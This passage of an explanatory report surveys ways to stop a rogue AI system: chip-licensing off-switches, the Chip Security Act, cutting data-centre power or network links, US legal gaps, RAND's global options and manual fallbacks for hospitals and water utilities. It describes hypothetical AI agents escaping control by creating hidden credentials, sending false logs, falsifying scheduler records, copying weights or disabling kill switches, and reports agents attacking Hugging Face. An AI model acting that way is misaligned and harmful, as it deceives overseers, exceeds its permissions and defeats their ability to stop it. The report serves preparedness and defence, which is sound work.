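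However, the blocks would not fail independently if they shared a design flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs on each chip. In one design, which uses no cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper may know half the secret bits and would have to guess about 25 of the 50, which takes around 2²⁵ attempts. If the block accepts one guess a second, this would take about a year.

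Petrie's main concern is a secret billion-dollar project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Unlocking a single chip in a laboratory would matter much less, since training a leading AI model takes thousands of them.

### Other ways to enforce a licence

A year earlier, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) had proposed a version that would be quicker to introduce because it uses firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. An update could add licensing to chips already sold, perhaps within a year, compared with two to four years for new hardware. Each licence would let one specific chip run for a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its work. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

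The chip would have to reject altered firmware, as well as genuine older versions that lack licensing. It would also need a record of used licences that the owner can't erase. Public documents suggest that the H100 has the necessary security features, but they don't specify how much protected memory is free. Petrie guesses that tens or hundreds of bits are. If a chip had 100 spare bits and each licence used up one, each would have to last more than 18 days to cover five years. Existing chips might therefore be unable to use short licences unless they requested fresh permission at every start, as the security blocks do.

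*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, for offline licensing, in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. At that speed, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. Training a large model would be impractical, but a small hostile program might still run. RAND compared the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features by licence. Intel's product shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with such locks, but it probably doesn't show that the locks would withstand a billion-dollar attack.

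*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious proposal. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything going in and out. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret keys inside and could blow fuses that permanently disable the chip. The second processor could enforce detailed rules, such as requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size. An authority could then stop large training runs without affecting smaller jobs on the same chips. The second processor's firmware would expire, perhaps every three months, and block the chip until the owner installed an update.

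| Design | When permission runs out | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | The chip halts | A design, and chips that seem to have the security features it needs |
| RAND's offline licensing | The chip slows to 1% | A design, and a similar commercial product from Intel |
| Embedded security blocks | The chip halts | A design, and some of the component circuits |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Depends on the rules | A design, and confidential computing, which does part of the job |

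All four are proposals. In April 2026, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) rates firmware licensing as easy to introduce but weak against tampering, and the sealed enclosure as strong but several years away.

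Governments might reasonably start with the weaker version. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorisation alongside export controls. It expects such measures to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, but doesn't claim they offer perfect security.

### How long a licence should last

As with the AI agents' keys, shorter licences cut off a hostile user sooner, but they also cut off legitimate users sooner if the licensing service goes down.

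Suppose licences last seven days and chips renew them daily. If the service fails just before a chip's next renewal, its licence has six days left, so legitimate users can keep working through an outage of about six days. If the authoriser instead decides to stop a chip just after renewing its licence, the chip can run for another seven days. In general, if a licence of length L is renewed at intervals of r, every running chip can keep working for at least L − r after the service fails, and a revoked chip can run for up to L after the decision to stop it.

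| Licence length | Renewed every | Outage that all running chips survive | Longest a revoked chip can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Hour | 23 hours | 1 day |
| 7 days | Day | 6 days | 7 days |
| 30 days | Day | 29 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | Week | 83 days | 90 days |

The delay also raises the threshold for acting. The threat in the earlier example would do 100 units of harm, and removing it would do 4 units of collateral harm, so the threshold was 4%. If the threat's harm is spread evenly over ten days and its chips run for another seven, removal can prevent only 30 units, and the threshold rises to about 13%. With a 30-day licence, all the harm could happen before the chips stopped.

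Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup for the usual connection. Licences need not be the same length for every chip. A regulator could give a hospital 30-day licences and a newly registered company one-day licences.

Measuring the allowance in calendar time is a simplification. Petrie's security blocks count operations, so a revoked chip that runs at half speed lasts twice as long but does no more work. The blocks also add each new licence to what is left of the old one, so to keep a constant reserve, the authoriser would have to issue seven days' worth of work at first and one day's worth each day after that. If it issued seven days' worth every day, the owner would have more than two months' allowance after ten days. In the firmware version, owners could save up licences, so Petrie wants chips to report which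 licences they have used before the regulator issues more.

A loss of power also erases the security blocks' allowance. If a data centre restarted during a licensing outage, none of its chips would work, even if they had six days of allowance left before the restart. An operator planning for a long isolation should include the licensing service in its dependency map.

### Knowing which chips to switch off

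A licence applies to a chip, but the threat is usually a program. To stop one program, the authoriser needs to know which chips are running it.

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 chips, and a customer is using 64 of them to run an AI agent that has started attacking other companies. The company's scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips, has a record of which 64 the customer is using. The authoriser can withhold the licences for those chips and leave the other 9,936 working. Without the record, it would have to stop all 10,000.

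The record also has to stay accurate until the licences expire. If the scheduler moves the agent to other chips after an hour, the original 64 stop up to a week later, probably while running another customer's work, and the agent continues elsewhere. The company could keep the agent on the same chips until they stopped, but a company with that much control could usually end the job itself.

Licences are therefore most useful when the operator is unwilling to help or has lost control, which is also when its records are least reliable. A thief has no reason to report what a stolen chip is doing, and an AI system that controls the scheduler could falsify the records. Without reliable records, the authoriser might have to stop every chip belonging to one owner or site. That would still be more selective than shutting down every chip of the same model.

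Even a correct list misses any copies that a hostile AI system has hidden on other licensed chips. Petrie suggests that future licences could permit only approved jobs or particular model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that the blocks could keep a signed log of the work they allowed. Chips with that feature would then not run an unapproved copy, but he leaves the design for later work.

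Security blocks can't be added to chips that customers already have. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If every new chip had an off-switch starting today, and owners kept their old ones, chips without a switch would provide 25% of the total after 20 months and about 6% after 40, though they would still do as much computing as they do now. An off-switch could help stop a project that needs large numbers of the newest chips, but not a threat that can run on a few hundred older ones.

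A firmware update could reach some of those older chips if their owners installed it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases, and that manufacturers make it a condition of the warranty. A thief could ignore these measures and keep using the old firmware.

### Stolen keys, lost keys and the power to refuse

Anyone who steals the authoriser's private key can disable the off-switch by signing licences for any chip that accepts them. Destroying every copy of the key stops every chip for good once its allowance runs out, because nobody can sign a new licence. Petrie recommends backups in several places, but each backup is another copy that someone could steal.

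Replacing a stolen key would be difficult. In the embedded design, the public key is part of the circuit, so the stolen private key works for as long as the chips do. Petrie would give each batch of chips a different key to limit how many chips one stolen key affects. The firmware version stores the public key in software, which the manufacturer can update. But the manufacturer signs those updates with its own key, and a thief with that key could install firmware that doesn't check licences.

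Another safeguard is to require signatures from several organisations. With five signers, the effects depend on how many must agree:

| Signatures needed, out of five | Keys a thief must steal to forge a licence | Signers who must refuse, or lose their keys, to stop a chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Requiring more signatures makes licences harder to forge but chips easier to stop. If five governments all had to sign, any one of them could shut down every chip in the scheme by refusing. With most dangerous powers, by contrast, a rule that everybody must agree prevents one party from acting alone. If only three of the five signatures were needed, three governments would have to refuse. Ansari notes that some proposals would require several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip, but that nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

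The authority could misuse this power even if the switch works as designed. A government might withhold licences from a newspaper or an opposition party, or threaten to withhold them from a foreign country's hospitals during a trade dispute. A more precise switch makes some abuses easier, because the government can punish one organisation without interrupting others whose complaints it would have to answer. Requiring a court's approval would help, but courts also approved the Spanish football blocks that cut off unrelated websites. A court order would work better combined with a short time limit, a published record of refusals, and a rule that some essential users always receive licences. The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees includes "irrevocably allowed workloads" among its possible rules.

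Petrie's 2025 paper does not address who should decide. In 2024 he argued that it should probably not be the chip manufacturers, because they might grant licences they ought to refuse in order to avoid bad publicity. Manufacturers could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved.

### NVIDIA's objection and foreign buyers

NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips that such a scheme would cover, has publicly opposed off-switches. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*), the company called them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It pointed out that its chips run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, and argued that a built-in switch creates a single point of failure and would damage trust in American technology.

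NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers found flaws that could let others tamper with the system. The comparison is only partly fair to chip licences. A licence doesn't have to reveal what a chip is computing, and a published licensing scheme is not a secret backdoor. Governments could also require licences only for the large AI chips in data centres, and not for those in scanners and cars. But NVIDIA is right that licensing creates a single point of failure, because losing the signing keys could stop every chip that depends on them.

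NVIDIA also objects that owners would have no say, and compares the switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts tracking and diagnostic software that customers choose to use. Licences can't be optional, because a hostile owner would decline them.

Foreign buyers have particular reason to worry that another country could switch off their computers. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China demanded documents from NVIDIA about an alleged kill switch in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that the chip had one. Since an alleged switch caused this much suspicion, a real one under American control would probably lead to some lost sales. Ansari considers this political problem the main objection to remote shutdown, ahead of the technical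 ones.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues would publish the whole design so that each country could inspect it, and let several states control the rules together. Inspectors could also take apart a sample of finished chips to check that they match the design. This might reassure a country that shared control of the rules, but a country with no share would learn from the inspection only that the switch works as described.

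### The US Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of advanced American chips to China. Its main requirement is to find out where chips are. The version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June gives the Commerce Department one year to require a mechanism on exported chips that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted them. Some early reports described the bill as a step towards kill switches, and one that Slashdot quoted said it "leaves the door open" to them.

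Supporters describe it the same way. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, lists location verification before export and mandatory reports of suspected diversion. An exporter might not even have to change the chip, because a March version of the bill, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that owners could move missing or misused chips around before an audit they expected.

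If Commerce chose electronic checks, they could locate a chip by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the signed reply takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years. He also describes a proposal called region locking, which would turn the location check into an off-switch by disabling any chip whose location can't be verified. The bill's requirement to detect diversion doesn't include this step.

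An off-switch would most likely come through a later provision. In the March text, Commerce has two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms and may then take up to two more years to require any it considers appropriate. The original bill said it "shall" require them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the government would spend about $12 million on it by 2031. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's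 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA had put nothing in writing and did not answer requests for comment.

Soon afterwards, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips' locations for government audits. Eastland reported this in early December 2026 and also wrote that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, with few changes, in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

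## Cutting power or network links to a data centre

AI chips on sale today work without a licence, so stopping them against their holder's wishes requires cutting power or network links to the place where they are. A data centre keeps its servers in cabinets called racks. Rows of racks fill a hall, and a building may have several halls. The data centre draws power from the electricity grid and has network cables from several companies. A whole building is easier to find and shut off than a single rack, but it contains more computers that belong to somebody else. There is also "no single plug to pull" (Axios, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, 2026), because a powerful AI system runs on many computers at once.

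| What to shut off | Who can do it | How long it takes | Who else loses service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | Data centre staff | Seconds by remote control, minutes by hand | Anyone else with a server in the rack |
| Hall | Data centre staff | Seconds, if the hall has an emergency switch | Everyone in the hall |
| Building | Data centre staff | Minutes, because the generators and batteries have to go off too | Everyone in the building |
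| Network links | Data centre staff, or the companies that own the cables | Minutes from inside, hours or days from outside | Everyone who uses those links |
| Grid connection | The electricity company or grid operator | Seconds to disconnect, but hours or days until the backup fuel runs out | Everyone in the building, and any neighbours on the same power line |

The times are rough and assume that whoever has to act is willing.

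If a program is harming other people's computers, cutting the network links is usually the better first step. Staff can reverse it by reconnecting the cables, and the servers keep the contents of their memory, which may show investigators where else the program has spread. But the program keeps running and can still attack other machines in the building. Cutting the power stops it but wipes the memory and may corrupt other customers' files.

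Staff can unplug every network cable in the room where the cables enter the building. If they refuse, the authorities have to approach each network company separately. Suppose there are ten companies, and each independently has a 95% chance of cutting its link in time. The chance that all ten succeed is about 60%, and one open link may be enough for the program to escape.

An operator can also limit a link's bandwidth in advance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users in text but could not usefully join a training run spread over several sites. The limit would also slow anyone copying the model's weights. If the weights take up one terabyte, a link of ten gigabits a second can transmit them in about 13 minutes. At ten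 megabits a second, the copy takes more than nine days, yet the link can still send 400 characters a second to each of 3,000 users. The delay gives defenders more time to act, provided no copy has already left.

### Keeping AI hardware apart from other computing

The harm from a shutdown depends heavily on where the operator put the AI hardware. Suppose a building has four halls of 100 racks each, and 100 of the 400 racks hold AI chips. A hostile AI agent is running somewhere on those 100. Switching off any rack for a day does 0.2 units of harm to its users, and the agent would do 100 units if nobody stopped it. The threshold for acting is again the collateral harm divided by the harm prevented.

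| Arrangement | Racks that lose power | Collateral harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI racks spread over all four halls | 400 | 80 | 80% |
| AI racks together in one hall | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| AI racks in one hall, with ten rows that staff can switch off separately | 10 | 2 | 2% |

The last arrangement works only if staff know which row the agent is using.

If the AI racks are spread out, staff could instead switch off those 100 racks one at a time. That would also limit the harm to 20 units, but it would be slow. A rack usually has two power feeds in case one fails, so there would be 200 switches to turn off. Two technicians, each taking 30 seconds per switch, would need 50 minutes, and any rack missing from their list would stay on.

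Even a separate hall may contain something that the rest of the building needs. If the program that controls the cooling runs on a server in the AI hall, for example, switching off that hall could overheat the other three. The operator has to trace such dependencies just as the water company did.

Companies that train large models already group their chips together, because the chips have to exchange data quickly. Mixed halls are more likely where companies run finished models for customers. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training one. The sites that could run a dangerous system are therefore smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could have trained it.

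Somebody also has to know which buildings contain AI chips. Scher and Thiergart want that information to check whether countries are keeping an agreement to limit AI development. They would have inspectors visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Sites with few or no AI chips could be exempt. An inspector's record of which hall holds the chips would be just as useful in an emergency. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately if inspectors were given access. But they warn that groups of around 5,000 chips, located far apart, might train a large model together, so inspectors may have to cover fairly small sites as well.

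Even when AI chips are kept separate from other computers, a hostile AI system may share those chips with useful ones. The 100 racks in the example might also run a hospital's transcription service. The forum post *Idea safe fallback regulations for widely deployed AI* proposes that regulators require AI providers to keep weaker, safer models ready to take over when a dangerous one is shut down. The weaker models would need chips outside the hall that loses power.

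### Backup power and the rest of the grid

Data centres are designed to survive a power cut. When the grid supply fails, batteries run the servers for a few minutes while diesel generators start. If the tanks hold 48 hours of fuel, a hostile program can keep running for two days after the electricity company disconnects the site. Any homes on the same line would lose power immediately. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection was cut.

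In July 2024, about 70 data centres in Virginia left the grid after a high-voltage line failed, and in February 2025 about 40 switched to backup power at the same moment when another line malfunctioned, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Their equipment detected a disturbance and switched over automatically, as it would if an official cut the supply.

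The same events show a danger to other electricity users. Supply has to match demand from moment to moment, and too much or too little can make power plants fail. Demand fell by less than 2,000 megawatts each time, and PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, quickly reduced generation to match. Mike Bryson, a senior manager there, said the February event caused concern but no emergency. He worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 megawatts. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres dropped 3,000 megawatts of demand from PJM's grid within seconds in 2026.

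In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued a "level three" warning about data centres. Roberts (2026), in *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?*, explains that sudden swings in their power demand could cause widespread blackouts.

A government that ordered every data centre in a region to stop at once could cause the same kind of drop. The grid operator would cope better with a gradual shutdown. Disconnecting 3,000 megawatts in six steps of 500, five minutes apart, would take 25 minutes. That is short compared with the two days that generators can run on their fuel, but the order of the steps needs to be agreed in advance.

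### Why US authorities could not order a fast shutdown

If a data centre's operator is willing, it can switch off its own building. Colgan and colleagues ask what would happen if it was not. They conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its deployer's control. They place that step at the top of a ladder of six responses:

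| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor the system | Developer or deployer | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
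| 4 | Shut down the site | Data centre operator | The operator refuses, can't be reached or is compromised |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect it | Network companies, internet exchanges and the data centre's landlord | There are many links to cut, and the legal powers are unsuitable, untested or both |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Electricity company, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps it running, or the system uses computers abroad |

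Officials would use the sixth rung only after the others had failed. Those rungs could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI system has taken over the developer's own tools, or because people do not agree in time that it is out of control. Colgan and colleagues warn that these failures could happen together, because a capable AI system could cause them deliberately, for example by deceiving the people who would order the shutdown or falsifying the logs.

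In the main scenario, which is deliberately modest, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a data centre shared by many companies. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospital systems and utilities, and extracts payments it calls consulting fees. It creates extra credentials for itself and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor the machines it runs on.

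In that situation, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through a court, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues call disconnection from the grid "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including trouble finding where the agent is running, backup generators, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act.

The finding covers only American authorities and sites in the United States. Officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a true national emergency, so the scenario involves a less dangerous system. A shutdown achieves little against an agent that can move to other computers faster than officials can find it and issue an order. The legal gap matters most when a harmful system is in a known place and slow to move, and the people in charge of the site can't or won't act.

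In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models at short notice. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI ‘kill switch’ bill* warns that a model might copy itself elsewhere or disable the switch. Even if the model did neither, a switch held by the original developer would not work in the rented data centre, because the developer doesn't control the adapted agent. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

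### What remains when nobody has separated anything

If a hostile AI system had spread around the world and nobody knew which machines it was using, governments would have much cruder options. In a paper for RAND, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three that the United States might be able to use alone, quickly and worldwide. He thinks existing tools are unlikely to work reliably.

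One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics. At its strongest, a pulse produces a field of about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire. But a metal-clad building without windows would weaken the field tenfold. Large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings, and long power lines pick up much more of the pulse than short wires do. The attack might therefore destroy the grid that everyone uses while leaving many of the targeted servers intact.

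It would also take many weapons. One explosion would affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land (15 million square kilometres) would take about 150. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike and might respond in kind. Vermeer adds that nobody can find out how much damage the pulses would do without setting one off.

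Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States might try to take over the root servers of the Domain Name System (DNS), since nine of the 12 organisations that run them have their headquarters there. Most name lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. People would struggle to reach websites, but an AI system could keep working from a stored list of numerical addresses. Officials could instead make the largest network companies stop announcing routes to their addresses. That would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of those companies are outside American control.

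Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,500 internet exchanges, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would disrupt most internet traffic, though satellites and private cables would still carry some. All of these methods would also interrupt industrial control, finance and public safety systems, and none would remove the AI system from the computers it already occupied, where defenders would have to hunt for it without the internet.

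The third option is to release specialised AI programs. Some would copy themselves onto computers and use up the capacity that the hostile system needed, while others would find and delete the hostile system. This could be more selective than the other two options, but the programs are speculative and might get out of control themselves.

These estimates can't be compared directly with the harm from shutting down a data centre, because Vermeer assumes a global threat to human survival or to the US government and leaves out local measures. But even the worst-designed mixed building is a far smaller target than a continent's power grid, and Vermeer says that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if the targets are known and don't span the globe.

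RAND also asked people to make such decisions in an exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs, each designed for ten to 16 players in the roles of senior US national security officials. The players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin and learned, a week later in the game, that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Many players thought that by then it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

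They asked for experts who could quickly analyse an AI system, for secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure, and for a prepared plan to identify, track and shut down compromised machines. Most of all, they wanted to know who was attacking. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI.

An exercise like this shows what players think they would need but can't test whether it would work. Still, the difficulty of identifying an attacker is a good argument for preparing small shut-offs in advance. Retaliating against China would be a disaster if an AI agent was responsible, whereas disconnecting a compromised data hall makes sense whoever is behind the attack.

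### What to prepare in advance

When a company builds a hall for AI hardware, it can give the hall, and each row within it, separate power feeds, breakers and network connections at modest extra cost. Rewiring an occupied hall later would interrupt the customers the company wants to protect. The hall's shutoff switch should disconnect the batteries and generators as well as the grid, but leave fire alarms and emergency lighting on. It should also work by hand, in case an intruder has taken over the building's control software.

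Some shutdowns may have to happen faster than people can react. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Automatic shutdown is easier to justify for one row of racks than for a building, because a false alarm does less harm.

Staff also need an up-to-date register of which racks each tenant uses, which breakers feed them, what services depend on them and whom to call at night. An operator that rents out space may know only who pays the bill, so its contracts should require tenants to supply the rest, including the names of anyone they rent capacity to. Staff could still rely on a printed copy, or one on a separate computer, during the shutdown or if an agent falsified the main register.

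Tenants whose services can't stop need an agreement that lets them move their work to another site. In the example, 300 racks hold ordinary computers. If ten other sites each have room for 15 racks' worth of work, only half of it can move, and the companies have to decide in advance which half. They also have to check that the sites have not promised the same spare capacity to other customers. The backup site also needs to be far enough away to escape the same emergency. Many Amazon customers in the Gulf had no such site when two of the region's three zones failed together.

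The remaining task is to decide who may order a shutdown and on what evidence. A workable law would let an official or judge order the smallest shut-off that would stop the threat, initially for a few days, with a quick hearing for the operator and anyone else affected. It would protect an operator that obeyed from lawsuits by its tenants, and compensate bystanders if the order was mistaken. The order would also have to apply to whoever controls the backup power, because an electricity company can open its own breaker but usually has no right to enter a customer's building and stop the generators.

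## Preparing manual fallbacks for critical services

An official can order a data hall shut down with less hesitation if the hospital that uses it can work on paper for a week. In terms of the earlier threshold rule, a manual fallback lowers the collateral harm of almost any cut, whether the defender switches off a building, isolates a network or revokes a key. It also helps when an attacker breaks the computers. The American Hospital Association reported that CISA wants operators to practise moving to manual systems in case isolation fails and equipment stops working.

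### Deciding what the fallback has to deliver

The design starts from the delivery target the operator has already chosen. The hypothetical water company's target was 15 million litres a day, which needs three pumps. Its managers then decide what to give up, such as leak detection or full pressure at night, and for how long. Full tanks and tired staff can sustain the service for a weekend but not for three months.

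Staff are often the tightest limit. A post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week. If employees work 40 hours a week and are away a fifth of the time, each provides 32 hours, so the post needs 5.25 people. Staffing 40 pumping stations this way would take 210 people. If each station can run unattended for 12 hours, the company can instead send someone to each one twice a day. At 45 minutes a visit, including the drive, that is 60 hours of work a day, or eight shifts, which 14 people can cover.

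The stations also need supplies. A generator that burns 50 litres of diesel an hour uses 25,200 litres in three weeks. The Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to check that their support contracts give them priority in a crisis. Operators may also want to ask suppliers how many other customers have been promised the same priority. The Directorate further advises them to set up emergency communications in advance for their own staff and any outside firms they still need.

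Workers need paper copies of whatever they normally look up, including phone numbers, valve settings and the isolation plan itself. Some of this goes out of date quickly. If a hospital prints each ward's medication list every four hours, the copy is two hours old on average when the computers stop, and nurses have to ask about anything prescribed since it was printed.

### Hand operation, simple automation and safety devices

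People call several different arrangements "manual". They need different numbers of staff, and one of them doesn't deliver the service at all.

| Arrangement | Example at the water company | What it does while the control server is off | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand operation | A worker turns a valve wheel | Keeps water flowing while the worker is there | Needs trained people at every site |
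| Simple independent automation | A float switch starts a pump when the tank is low | Keeps water flowing unattended | Can't coordinate with other sites |
| Non-digital safety device | A spring-loaded valve opens when the pressure is too high | Prevents a burst pipe | Delivers no water |

A "manual" button on a touchscreen may belong in none of these rows, because it may only send a command through the controller the intruder has taken over. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from the US government's industrial control systems team, recommends that emergency plans assume the control system is actively working against safe operation.

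Cyber-informed engineering is a method for designing with that assumption in mind. In *Cyber Informed Engineering (CIE) Principles Slide Presentation*, Lampe and Wright (2024) describe it as using design decisions and engineering controls to remove or reduce ways to attack. Their employer, Idaho National Laboratory, is a US government research centre that has developed the method since 2015. Security specialists usually concentrate on keeping intruders out or detecting them. According to the laboratory, engineers using this method start with the physical harm an intruder could cause and can prevent it with manual or procedural controls as well as software.

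The method's twelve principles include design simplification, interdependency evaluation and planned resilience, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering* (2024). The *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* turns the principles into questions for engineers to ask at each phase of a system's life and is meant to complement existing security standards. A workshop version, the laboratory's *CIE Workbook for Hands-On Workshop* (2026), applies the method to a small town's water utility.

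Suppose a water company treats 625,000 litres an hour and adds 0.625 kilograms of chlorine an hour, which gives 1 milligram per litre. Its dosing pump can deliver up to 10 kilograms an hour, so an intruder who ran it at full speed would raise the dose to 16 milligrams per litre, four times the US limit for drinking water. If the company fits a smaller pump that delivers at most 1.25 kilograms an hour, the highest dose at normal flow is 2 milligrams per litre, whatever signal the controller sends.

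The intruder could still slow the water to a quarter of its normal flow, raising the dose to 8 milligrams. A mechanical flow switch that cuts the dosing pump's power below half flow would limit the dose to 4 milligrams. The switch and the smaller pump are both inexpensive, but the smaller pump leaves less room to raise the dose when the river is dirty. Neither device prevents underdosing, so somebody still has to test the water by hand.

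### A hospital laboratory on paper

Suppose a hospital laboratory has to disconnect its computers for 21 days. Doctors postpone routine tests but request 1,600 urgent ones a day. The blood analysers still work, but staff have to label samples, copy out results and phone the wards, so they can manage only 1,000 tests a day.

The backlog grows by 600 a day and reaches 12,600 after 21 days. When the computers return, the laboratory can do 2,000 tests a day, 400 more than doctors request, so it needs 12,600 / 400 = 31.5 days to catch up. The disruption lasts 52.5 days altogether. In general, if daily demand is d, manual capacity is m and spare daily capacity after the outage is s, each day of the outage adds (d − m)/s days of catching up, which is 1.5 days here.

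| Manual capacity per day | Backlog after 21 days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 18,900 | 47.25 |
| 1,000 | 12,600 | 31.5 |
| 1,300 | 6,300 | 15.75 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |

The hospital could clear only part of a backlog of urgent tests, because blood samples spoil within hours or days and a doctor who needed a result on Monday has little use for it two weeks later. Many of the 12,600 requests would lapse after doctors had treated their patients without the results. The hospital should therefore plan to avoid the backlog.

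If processing a test by hand takes six minutes of staff time, the missing 600 tests would take 60 staff hours a day, or about eight extra people on each day's rota. These could be billing staff, who have little to do while their computers are off, provided someone has trained them. A hospital that uses a different computer system could also take some of the samples.

If the laboratory can do only 1,000 of the 1,600 tests, doctors have to choose which ones. If 900 can't wait, the laboratory can do all of those and 100 others. The hospital needs to agree on the criteria for urgency beforehand, or doctors will mark too many samples "most urgent".

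### Entering the paper records afterwards

By the end of the outage, the laboratory has 21,000 results on paper. At two minutes each, typing them in takes 700 hours, or nearly nine working days for ten clerks. If the clerks make a mistake in 1% of them, 210 results will be wrong, so a second person should check at least the results where an error could cause harm, such as blood groups.

Results are easier to match to the right patient if the paper forms have pre-printed numbers and staff copy the patient's hospital number onto each one. Until clerks finish entering the forms, the computer record has a three-week gap in which nothing seems to have happened. With a visible warning on each affected record, doctors would know to check the paper file before prescribing.

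The old database may also be wrong, because an intruder could have changed it before anyone noticed. Staff can compare a sample of its entries with older backups or printed reports before treating it as the master copy.

### Restoring power by hand in Ukraine, 2015

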